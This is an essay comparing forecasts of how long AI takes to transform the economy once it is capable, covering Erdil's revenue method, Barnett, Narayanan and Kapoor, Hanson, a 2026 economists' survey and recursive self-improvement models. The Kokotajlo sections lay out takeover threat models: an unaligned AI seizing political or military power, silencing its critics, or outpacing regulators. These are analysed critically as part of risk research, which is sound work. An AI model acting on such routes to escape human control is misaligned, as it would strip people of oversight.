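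If the median for capability is 12.5 years away and the chance of its arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, is constant, the probability of capability reaches two-thirds after about 20 years. Replacing 75% with Barnett's 70% puts the median for growth about 23 years away, and using his 80% puts it about 18 years away. His own answer of 20 years or slightly more therefore matches this calculation with no lag. He may still expect some lag, since the exact shape of his forecast is unknown, but his dates do not require one. The doubts about his model that he included in 2023 would have had the same kind of effect.

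For the milder threshold of 5% growth, Barnett's date is the same as his date for capability.

Erdil's two dates from March are about five years apart. He said 5% growth, sustained for a couple of years, was more than 30 years away and perhaps a bit less than 40, and settled on 35. US growth at the time was about 2–2.5%, so AI would have to roughly double it. AI might do that before it could do every remote job, but Erdil puts the growth later, so he evidently expects some delay between capability and growth. However, the five years is the difference between two rough guesses, and he did not present it as an estimate of the lag.

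In the conversation where Erdil put growth 35 years away, he put remote work about 30 years away, a gap of about five years. A few weeks later, in April, he put remote work 20 years away. Subtracting the April figure from the earlier 35 years gives 15, in the middle of the one-to-two-decade range, but this is a mistake because ten of those 15 years come from mixing forecasts made on different occasions.

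### Erdil's twenty years to automated remote work

The April date is derived in the most detail. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) first estimated how much revenue AI would earn if it did all remote work. About 60% of US output goes to labour, and jobs that can be done from home account for 46% of US wages, so these jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives a world total of $30 trillion. Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion because remote jobs account for a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

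He then looked for a trend that would reach $20 trillion. He chose the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, because the company publishes figures every quarter and sells to large technology firms as well as AI companies. Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, so revenue would have to grow 200-fold, which is between seven and eight doublings. If it kept doubling about once a year, that would take seven to eight years.

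Erdil expected Nvidia's growth to slow down. Since early 2023 its annualized revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter. At that pace it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which he considered far too pessimistic. He settled on a curve between linear and exponential growth, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles, compared with 50% for linear growth. He used the internet as a precedent. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, and then grew about ten times more slowly. After inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

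The result is very sensitive to the assumed slowdown. Suppose revenue starts at $100 billion and first doubles in one year. It reaches $20 trillion after about 8 years with no slowdown, 11 years if the growth rate falls by 10% with each doubling, 18 years if it falls by 20% and 33 years if it falls by 30%. (These round starting values are not Erdil's, so the 33 years need not match his 20.) A 10% slowdown therefore doesn't support a timeline of several decades, although Erdil claimed that any slowdown would. He acknowledged that the 30% mattered for the exact date, and he gave full automation within ten years a 30% chance. Anthropic's roughly tenfold growth in revenue during 2025 is some evidence against an early slowdown.

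He then checked whether there would be enough computation by that date. He expected that AI would at first need at least as much computation as the brains of the people it replaced. On current trends in chip prices, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres in 20 years' time would provide about 10²⁶ operations per second, around ten times the capacity of all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together provided about 4 × 10²¹, equivalent to 4 million brains. By this test, 20 years would be long enough if annual spending rose a hundredfold. AI might need less time, since there would then be ten times as much computation as the test requires.

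### How much of Erdil's forecast is lag

Erdil's revenue method estimates when AI will have a given economic impact, although he uses it to forecast when AI will have the necessary capabilities. AI cannot earn $20 trillion a year from remote work until customers are paying for it, so the 20 years already include any time they need to adopt it. When Patel asked him that month about a capability milestone, the arrival of a drop-in remote worker, he gave the same date, around 2045. He specified that it would have to do "literally everything" that people can do remotely. Either he expects almost no lag for remote work or he did not distinguish capability from impact. Adding another decade or two for deployment to his 2045 date would probably count some of the delay twice.

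The threshold could also be too high. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the wages, it would earn $2 trillion, and full automation would come three or four doublings of revenue earlier. Erdil replies that AI will not be that cheap when it first takes over the hardest tasks. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the online research that AI agents do. He estimated that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per top-end chip, close to world output per person, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had improved a great deal.

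Erdil's explanations for the long wait are almost all about missing capabilities. Patel also interviewed Tamay Besiroglu, with whom Erdil had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu counted about three major advances in the preceding ten years: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning in fields such as mathematics and coding. Over that period, the computation used for training had grown by nine or ten powers of ten. He thought it could grow by only three or four more before spending on AI took up a sizeable share of world output. Several abilities were still missing, such as pursuing a goal over a long time, acting independently, and combining text with images and sound. He expected a complete remote worker about five years earlier than Erdil did.

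Erdil expected another advance of this size before 2030, but he guessed it would not be the ability to act independently. In the podcast with Barnett, he described Anthropic's model Claude playing an old Pokémon game. Claude had read enough about the game to tell a human player how to get out of one cave, but it took about three days to get out when it played the game itself. Erdil thought a trillion words of records of AI systems carrying out plans could easily fix this, but nobody had such data or knew how expensive it would be to produce. This evidence is from early 2025, and AI agents have improved a great deal since, so this part of his case is more out of date than his argument about revenue.

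Patel objected that the remaining work might be small, since teaching a language model to hold a conversation, and later to reason, had taken only about 1% more computation. Besiroglu replied that these steps look easy only because so much had to be built first, and that in 2015 a reasoning model would have seemed impossible. Erdil added that people think jobs are simpler than they are. Booking flights, for example, is only a small part of a travel agent's job, so an AI that could do it would not replace the agent. If he is right, a firm may buy AI that does one task well and still keep its staff, because the AI cannot yet do the rest of the job. Observers could mistake this for slow adoption.

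Erdil made one argument in the podcast that does support a deployment lag, which is that most of the hard work comes after the invention. A light bulb was useless in 1870 because homes had no electricity, and he said Edison grew rich mainly by bringing about the investments that made the bulb useful. He did not estimate how long the equivalent work would take for AI. For remote jobs, much of that work is already done, since the people who do them work on computers connected to the internet.

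His near-term forecasts also suggest that he doesn't expect slow adoption. He guessed that the economy would be about 5% larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. He contrasted this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.5–0.6% over ten years, which he thought wrongly assumed that AI would hardly improve. Since 2023 he had also shortened his timeline for remote work from 40 years to 30. The most informative evidence for him was that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected, which mattered more than impressive results in mathematics.

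Erdil also expects much of the adoption to come before full capability. He gives only about a 10% chance that, within ten years, AI research will speed up tenfold for several months without a large increase in computing power. He thinks AI progress is more likely to accelerate only after AI has automated much of the economy, because faster progress needs the extra chips, data and investment that a larger economy can provide. On this view, firms will already be using AI for a large share of their work by the time it gains the last missing abilities. The remaining lag could then be short, even though the whole process takes 20 years or more.

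## The view that the lag adds several decades

People who expect the longest waits seldom say how many years they would add to the date when AI could do most jobs. They usually say "decades" and count from today's AI, not from that date. Those decades include time for AI to gain abilities it doesn't yet have as well as time for adoption. Only the adoption time is deployment lag, and it may be much shorter than the rest.

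### Barnett's three reasons

In a 2021 essay, Barnett gave three reasons for long timelines. First, most technologies take decades to go from first development to wide impact. Second, people overrate how general AI is. Many AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s expected that mastering chess would lead to mastering other tasks, and Barnett thought people in 2021 were making a similar mistake about how far recent progress would go. Third, regulation would slow AI down, as it had slowed nuclear energy. He thought these effects would "add a few decades to our timelines" even on some of Cotra's more optimistic assumptions, and he found it difficult to see how transformative AI could arrive within 50 years.

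Fifty years from 2021 is 2071, and Cotra's median was about 2050, so the three reasons together must add at least 21 years. Barnett didn't divide this total between them. He tentatively ranked them by importance in the order he had written them, with deployment lag first, and found regulation the hardest to predict. If lag accounts for a third of the 21 years, it adds seven years, and if it accounts for half, it adds a little over ten. "A few decades" could also mean 30 years, which would make the figures 10 and 15. The claim about past technologies suggests a longer lag than any of these, but Barnett's total doesn't require one.

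In 2023 he explained that the deployment lag starts once transformative AI is fully developed. On this account, two of his three reasons make the capability date later, because the argument about generality concerns how hard development is and regulation delays its completion. Only the remaining reason adds to the lag. Some of his readers would have classified regulation differently, because they thought governments could restrict products in public use far more easily than code that researchers write and test inside a company. If they were right, regulation would barely delay capability and would mostly lengthen the lag.

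Barnett changed his mind most about generality. In 2021 he couldn't see how to make a descendant of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, manage a corporation. A critic objected that the same reasoning would prove that people can't manage corporations either, since nothing in their evolutionary past resembled one. The critic added that Cotra had attempted to estimate in her report how large models would have to become to do such things. By 2023 Barnett thought AI could probably do something very similar to a chief executive's work within perhaps five years, and he said he would rewrite that part of the essay.

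He now put more weight on trust, arguing that large corporations would not appoint an AI chief executive just because a language model could act like one. People have much informal experience of how reliable other people are but very little of how reliable AI is, so he expected them to demand a long record of exceptional performance before they accepted AI in safety-critical work, even where it already did better than a person. Such distrust adds to deployment lag because it delays the use of systems that already work. The critic agreed that people might be slow to trust an AI executive, and disputed only whether AI would be slow to become capable of the job.

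Barnett's example of such distrust is less convincing. He said regulators were sceptical of Tesla's Autopilot although it seemed to do what people wanted in perhaps more than 99% of situations. But a car that goes wrong in one situation out of a hundred does not yet drive well, so regulators who hold it back are mostly responding to a missing capability.

Barnett's overall forecast had also moved from long timelines to medium ones, mostly because he had reflected on other questions and been surprised by how fast AI had progressed. He had no fundamental doubts about the essay's arguments, and he still thought people underrated the one about regulation. Yet the forecast he published that May allowed only one to three years for ordinary deployment without regulation. That is closer to the critics' estimate of about five years for all three effects together than to the decades that technologies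 usually take. His later view therefore doesn't support adding several decades for adoption alone.

### From a new method to a reorganised economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the fullest recent case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, will change the economy through a slow and uncertain process that people and institutions can steer. They expect transformative effects to take decades.

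Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into methods, applications and adoption, which move at different speeds. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates this with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and diffusion comes only when law firms adopt the tool en masse. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor split adoption into early adoption, when individuals learn to use a product, and adaptation, when organisations, laws and institutions change to make the most of it. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slide presentation based on the essay, gives an example of early adoption from programming, in which individuals use AI code editors to create simple apps.

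Each of these stages has its own speed limit. Progress in methods is slowed partly because researchers concentrate on popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that effects on the economy would be gradual even if researchers could speed up progress in methods without limit, because benefits and harms come from using AI.

Applications can develop only as fast as a product can learn from the conditions in which people will use it. Learning can be fast where mistakes have no consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which each better version could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for the next. This took more than two decades, because safety restricted how much they could expand the driving at each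 step. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever errors have serious consequences and simulation is poor, and they extend the point to knowledge that requires experiments on people, as in drug trials or economic policy.

AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. The two decades therefore reflect how much data past AI systems needed, and future systems may need far less. This is a good answer about learning, but faster learning does less to shorten the time others need to check what the AI has learned. An examiner can pass a teenager after a short test because everyone knows roughly what teenage drivers are like, but an unfamiliar kind of driver has to drive many miles before anyone knows how often it has rare accidents. Barnett's point about trust would therefore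 still apply even if a car could learn to drive in an afternoon.

Early adoption is limited by how fast users learn. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a product, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. The gap between access and use can be large. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use then rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that chose the model automatically. This is evidence against a lag of decades, because a single release brought about a change that users hadn't made themselves.

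Product updates cannot remove the limits on adaptation. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it, because coordinating a replacement is hard. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up steps that were not holding a process back. Earlier software already made those steps fast, and regulation or other outside constraints often slow the steps that remain. In law and scientific research, competition can cancel the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, neither is better off and the case takes just as long.

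### Hanson's argument from general-purpose technologies

The economist Robin Hanson bases his whole case on the adaptation stage. Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* uses "GPT" to mean *general-purpose technology*, one that spreads across most of the economy and needs many further inventions to deliver its benefits. Steam, electricity and the personal computer each took decades to have a large effect, because firms had to reorganise their processes and create new capital to go with them. Hanson thinks the economists who expected the internet to follow the same pattern were basically right, though many people said during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s that a new economy had made the old rules obsolete.

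Hanson gives no year or range narrower than "decades" for when AI will have a noticeable effect on the main statistics on economic growth or the share of people who work. That is a much lower bar than growth of 20–30% a year, so if he is right, transformative AI defined by such growth will take even longer, if it happens at all. Hanson expects transformative AI eventually, but he thinks a falling population might halt innovation first.

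Hanson also counts his decades from the language models that millions of people already pay for, so they include the time AI needs to become more capable. He gives a total without specifying how much of it is deployment lag. For example, if the process takes 30 years from ChatGPT's release in 2022, it ends in 2052. The lag is then seven years if AI becomes able to do most work in 2045, or 22 years if it reaches that point in 2030.

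Hanson says that he follows the technical details of this boom less closely than he did those of the 1980s boom, when he was an AI researcher, and that he doesn't need them to see the big picture. His forecast is therefore robust to hype, but it also doesn't change when AI learns to do something new. Andrew McAfee, who also knows the research on general-purpose technologies, expects generative AI to have its effects sooner, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that adding economic value takes a lot more than that, and that many who have tried have found it hard.

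Hanson responds to McAfee's reasons, but a comment under Hanson's post raises a harder problem. The commenter agrees that businesses take a long time to absorb new technologies. Most of the American interstate highways, for example, were built in the 1950s and 1960s, but their full effect on logistics came only in the 1980s and 1990s. The commenter adds that AI might eventually be smart enough to do some of the reorganising itself, though they thought this was a long way off. Earlier technologies such as the steam engine could not do this, so if AI can, past delays may be a poor guide to the later part of the process, however well they describe the early part.

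### Why high-stakes uses would come last

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. Their main evidence is a study of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend or a child will be mistreated. Most of these uses still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Few use more complex machine learning, and none use the newest methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to anticipate how it will fail once people depend on it.

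Their example is the health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm for such tasks because of experiences like this, the American regulator's supervision of medical devices, and the strict rules for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act.

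The sepsis tool is good evidence that a developer's own tests can badly overstate what a product can do. It is more ambiguous evidence about the lag, because a hospital that stops using a tool that misses most cases is not slow to adopt a capable system. If forecasters count a system as capable only once it works on real wards, much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes before the capability date.

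AI Futures Project regards the entire category as an outdated product of the 2010s, when predicting reoffending or sepsis was among the few things AI seemed useful for. It says later AI came into both law and medicine through other uses. One study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most tasks are mundane even in a high-risk profession. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors reported using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. AI Futures Project's figure of 76% for clinical use of ChatGPT is much higher, but the two surveys asked different questions, and neither measured how much of a doctor's work AI was doing.

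Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument here if the milestone is about the share of work AI does. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still does the rest of the job and is still legally liable. But this use of chatbots weakens their prediction that high-stakes settings will be decades behind, because doctors were using a modern language model within a couple of years, though only for advice. The argument from safety also leaves out the large part of the economy where mistakes do little harm, so on its own it can't explain why AI should take decades to do most office work.

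### Decades before the capability date, or after it

Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a number of years for the deployment lag. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. They declined to offer a scenario for 2035 or 2045. They think such forecasts only make sense to people who already expect superintelligence, and they describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction, since people's choices could lead to very different futures.

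Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to giving a number in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with three *AI 2027* authors that Nicholas Carlini organised and first drafted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. This is a forecast about capability rather than a 50-year deployment lag, and it puts the date when AI can do *every* job later than 2075. AI could still become able to do most jobs much earlier, because "many jobs" could be a small share of the total.

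The 50 years follow from how they think AI acquires skills. They don't believe a laboratory can produce strong AGI, which the statement defines as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything those humans do faster and more cheaply. They think building it will require a feedback loop with the real world, and that this will limit the pace. Second Thoughts discusses this argument in *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay.

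In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan argued that AI can learn to handle unusual cases without anyone programming each one by hand, but that it will often have to learn inside real organisations while doing real tasks, which takes time. Cotra asked what would happen if AI became much better at transferring skills from fields where training data is easy to collect, such as games and code, to fields where it isn't. If that works, firms could deploy an AI that can already do the job, and this source of delay would largely disappear. According to one account of the debate, Narayanan conceded that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

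If Narayanan is right about how AI learns, firms have to use AI for years before it can do their work. Most of the diffusion then comes before the capability date, as in Erdil's forecast, and the remaining lag could be quite short. It would therefore be a mistake to take a capability date of, say, 2030 from someone who expects AI laboratories to automate their own research and add 30 years to it, citing Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't think AI could become that capable so soon.

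The joint statement says that if strong AGI is both developed and deployed within a decade, the normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful. The three *AI 2027* authors gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI at the time, so each thought it at least about as likely as not to exist by that deadline. The two sides largely agree about the period before strong AGI. Both expect industries to hand over tasks gradually, as they become convinced that AI is reliable and build the workflows it needs. Both also think it possible that AI will beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

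Much of the apparent dispute about diffusion is therefore about when AI will become reliable and general, but some of it is about diffusion itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that improvements in capability won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. They apply this even to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent system could remove some of those limits, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

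The slow view therefore lacks an estimate that forecasters need, which is how long the economy would take to change if a laboratory did build strong AGI in 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of air traffic control and slow-moving institutions suggests a long time. But they agree that the framework would fail if the system were also deployed soon, which suggests that they would not defend an estimate of several decades for that case.

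### What economists expect if AI becomes very capable by 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering the question, because it asked economists to assume the capability and forecast the consequences. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and collected forecasts for the United States. Its final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate track records, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

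Participants considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI could match today's human workers on cost and reliability. The instructions stressed that the scenarios described capability and not adoption, which regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay.

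On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth in US output.

| Group | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, all scenarios | 2045–49, rapid progress | 10th to 90th percentile, 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
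| General public | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Fifteen to twenty years after AI can do all this, the median economist expects the economy to grow only one percentage point faster than in their overall forecast. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% for 20 years would make output about 21% higher. Even the economists' 90th percentile is far below the 20–30% growth in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. Their median doesn't pass 5% by 2049 either, so the survey implies a lag of roughly two decades or more before the economy reaches that milder milestone, if it ever does. The AI experts' median passes 5% by the late 2040s, which is consistent with a lag of up to about two decades.

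The timing of the economists' forecasts suggests they expect a small effect more than a long delay. Their median forecast under rapid progress is already 3.3% for 2025–29, before AI reaches the scenario's end point, and it rises only to 3.5% over the next two decades. If they expected slow diffusion to delay a large effect, the second figure should be well above the first. The AI experts' medians do rise in this way, from 3.7% to 5.3%.

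The economists' employment forecast follows a similar pattern. If AI progress is rapid, they expect the share of adults who are working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of the fall to AI, or around 10 million jobs. That would be a serious disruption, but most of the workforce would remain 20 years after AI had surpassed people at most tasks.

The sample limits how reliable these medians are. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known names, such as Nobel laureates. Respondents were also younger and more likely to be European than the invited economists, but weighting the answers to correct for experience and region made little difference. The economists were also forecasting for a scenario they thought unlikely, and they were much less certain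 about it than about their overall forecasts.

Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about AI's long-run economic effects came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different views of how fast AI would improve. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, and in Anthropic's survey the two groups disagreed mainly about capability. If Karger and colleagues are right, better forecasts of AI capability would not settle most of the disagreement about its long-run economic effects.

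Economists who model very advanced AI offer the most direct challenge to a median of 3.5%, because in some of their models growth causes further growth. Anton Korinek has modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. The rapid scenario includes autonomous researchers and robots for any factory, which seem to be most of what such growth requires. But the scenario covers "most tasks" rather than all of them. If people still have to do some essential part of the work, that part can hold back the growth of everything else, and output could rise slowly even in firms that had adopted AI completely.

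## The view that economy-wide adoption is the wrong thing to date

Some forecasters could accept a lag of several decades without changing the dates they care about. They mainly worry about people losing control of advanced AI, which they think could happen while growth statistics still look ordinary.

Kokotajlo argued this in 2020, years before *AI 2027*, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He wanted forecasters to date the "point of no return", the day people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risks, though he thought the loss would more likely be gradual than happen on a single day. The point of no return might come when a company deploys a dangerous system, when the system finishes training, or years earlier because of what less advanced AI had already done.

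He thought Cotra's definition of transformative AI was much better than one based on the first year in which world output doubles. He objected to two inferences people drew from growth. Some had told him that transformative AI must be at least five years away, since otherwise AI would already be adding to output. Others said that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032 should give almost the same chance to 8% growth by 2025. Both assume that growth picks up early and smoothly on the way to advanced AI.

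### Two lags instead of one

Kokotajlo's basic argument, which doesn't depend on any particular disaster, is that faster growth and a loss of control would each require certain AI capabilities and then some time to follow from them. He saw no reason to expect the two sets of capabilities to arrive together, or the two delays to be equal. He therefore thought that anyone who used growth to date the point of no return had to show that the two would coincide.

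This is a good reason to doubt the stand-in, but it doesn't establish which event comes first. Kokotajlo conceded that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. His claim that it will probably come first needs separate support.

Kokotajlo's argument matters more if the deployment lag is longer. Suppose, to use invented dates, that AI becomes capable in 2030 of both taking control from people and accelerating economic growth, and that people lose control in 2032. If growth takes 20 years to respond, it accelerates 18 years after people lose control, but if it takes three years, the gap is one year. Kokotajlo expects a short lag, so the two dates are fairly close in his forecasts. The gap matters most to someone who expects very capable AI soon but slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, but they don't think a laboratory could build such AI that soon.

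### Routes to the point of no return

Kokotajlo listed ways people could lose control before economic growth accelerates, including an AI system gaining political or military power. He suggested that the skills this requires might be easier to develop than those needed to speed up the whole economy, but his only support was that researchers have previously misjudged which skills are hard. His stronger argument is that a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant adviser, whereas AI replaces ordinary workers only when it costs less than they do. If the price fell tenfold a year, it would take three years to fall from a million dollars a day to a thousand, which is closer to what a highly paid professional earns.

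Kokotajlo also argued that taking power could be quicker than transforming an economy, which requires new products, tests and factories. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. But people remember Cortés because he succeeded, and Kokotajlo acknowledged that many wars last longer. He later added a possibility described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that regulation might keep AI from changing the economy until AI was powerful enough to get around the regulators. The regulation would then both lengthen the deployment lag and hide how powerful AI had become.

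An unaligned system might not need to take power if it could keep its opponents from being heard. In 2020 Kokotajlo described those opponents as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts. The system would only have to support the officials and executives who already thought the group was paranoid. This description is out of date. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged slower development, and Amodei called for regulation, according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. The people warning about AI are now much harder to ignore, but governments still might not act.

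Other routes don't require AI to have aims of its own. A company that dismissed the risks could use its AI to win the public argument, rival superpowers could keep their best systems off the market, or persuasive AI could damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer agree on safeguards. Kokotajlo observed that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. This suggests causing a catastrophe is easier than accelerating growth, but it affects AI timelines only if AI makes the catastrophe more likely.

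He argued that having so many routes made it more likely that at least one would happen. However, the routes aren't independent, because those that begin with an unaligned system all fail if developers can align their systems or can reliably tell when they haven't.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the European conquests. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. The precedent shows that power can shift decisively without a visible change in growth, but not how often this happens, and he warned against relying on it heavily.

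Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, still expected growth to accelerate first. According to Kokotajlo's later account of their conversation, Christiano thought that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than past products. Companies could therefore deploy each generation and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. Kokotajlo worried that research would instead outrun deployment. By the time one generation of AI had raised growth above its usual 3%, developers might have built several better ones, at least one of which could quickly cause the point of no return. In one of his scenarios, growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. A forecaster waiting for 20–30% growth would then get no warning from the statistics.

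### Why a few companies might be enough

The idea that research could advance faster than deployment rests mostly on *AI R&D automation*, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. A company uses its current model to find more efficient training methods, uses those methods to build a more capable model, and then uses the new model for the next round of research. Only AI companies have to adopt AI for this to work, so AI could keep getting more capable while hospitals, law firms and factories carried on much as before.

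Readers of Barnett's 2023 forecast made this argument against it. One commenter accepted his point that the world's chips could run too few AI workers to replace the human workforce, but replied that if timelines were very short, developers would use those workers for AI research rather than spread them across the economy. Another commenter had found no estimate of the number of human machine-learning researchers above 300,000 and thought the true number was below 100,000. Ten million AI workers would be about 0.3% of the world's labour force but, by these figures, at least 33 times the number of human researchers, and perhaps more than 100 times.

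The second commenter added that a developer would have to teach each skill only once for all the copies to have it, though even this would take some time. People could do the physical tasks, because AI research and chip production are small parts of the economy. Regulators would also be less likely to delay systems that worked only inside a few companies.

This was part of the commenter's argument that Barnett's 2% chance of transformative AI before 2030 was too far below the 28% from Davidson's model, since automated research might avoid much of the delay from regulation and robots. Barnett raised the published figure to 5% and later to 18%. The increase overstates how far he changed his mind, because he said the final version gave an unrealistically high chance to the years before 2027.

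Barnett thought it at least somewhat likely that a company would train something close to AGI within four years. Much of the dispute was therefore about what would follow. He expected AI to speed up research across the whole economy, and he didn't expect one system to race ahead of everyone else. If progress depended mainly on compute, he argued, a system that started without power would struggle to improve rapidly unless it first took over the chip industry. A commenter replied that a sufficiently large training run was dangerous in itself, even if nobody deployed the result, but Barnett was not convinced.

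### What could stop the loop

Erdil's 10% chance of a large acceleration from software alone rests on three doubts. He thinks a researcher's job is as messy as other remote work, so AI is unlikely to automate it much earlier. He expects research to run short of data and of computing power for experiments, however many AI researchers there are. He also points out that many important software improvements seem to work only at large scale, so software progress could slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. Erdil called these arguments "not very strong", and thought the acceleration was about as likely as not if they failed. His 10% therefore implies only about a 20% chance that they fail, which is a lot of confidence to place in arguments he considers weak.

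*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is a more formal treatment. It examines when AI progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power.

Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given level of capability. Better efficiency affects the speed of further improvement in two ways. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find, and greater efficiency also produces more capable models, which then help with the research. The acceleration sustains itself if

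*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1.

Here *a* is the direct effect of efficiency on the speed of improvement, *b* is the effect of efficiency on capability, and *c* is the effect of capability on the speed of improvement. Suppose, with invented values, that *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8. The total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, so a burst of progress fades. If better AI researchers raise *c* to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1, and each advance speeds up the next enough to sustain the acceleration. In traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, which is why steady progress there has required ever more researchers.

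Cunningham and colleagues applied the condition to real systems by measuring capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index. They estimated that each extra point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers' reported gains suggest that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents launched. Compounded over ten points, a 9% gain would raise research productivity about 2.4-fold, compared with the fourfold rise the model requires. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

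This result is much less decisive than the two percentages make it seem. In a note for METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI systems, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed several possible bottlenecks but didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Progress can also be fast below the threshold, because companies keep adding chips and staff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also distinguishes the threshold from the speed of progress in its abstract, and adds that feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. Watching how fast models improve therefore isn't enough to tell whether the threshold has been crossed.

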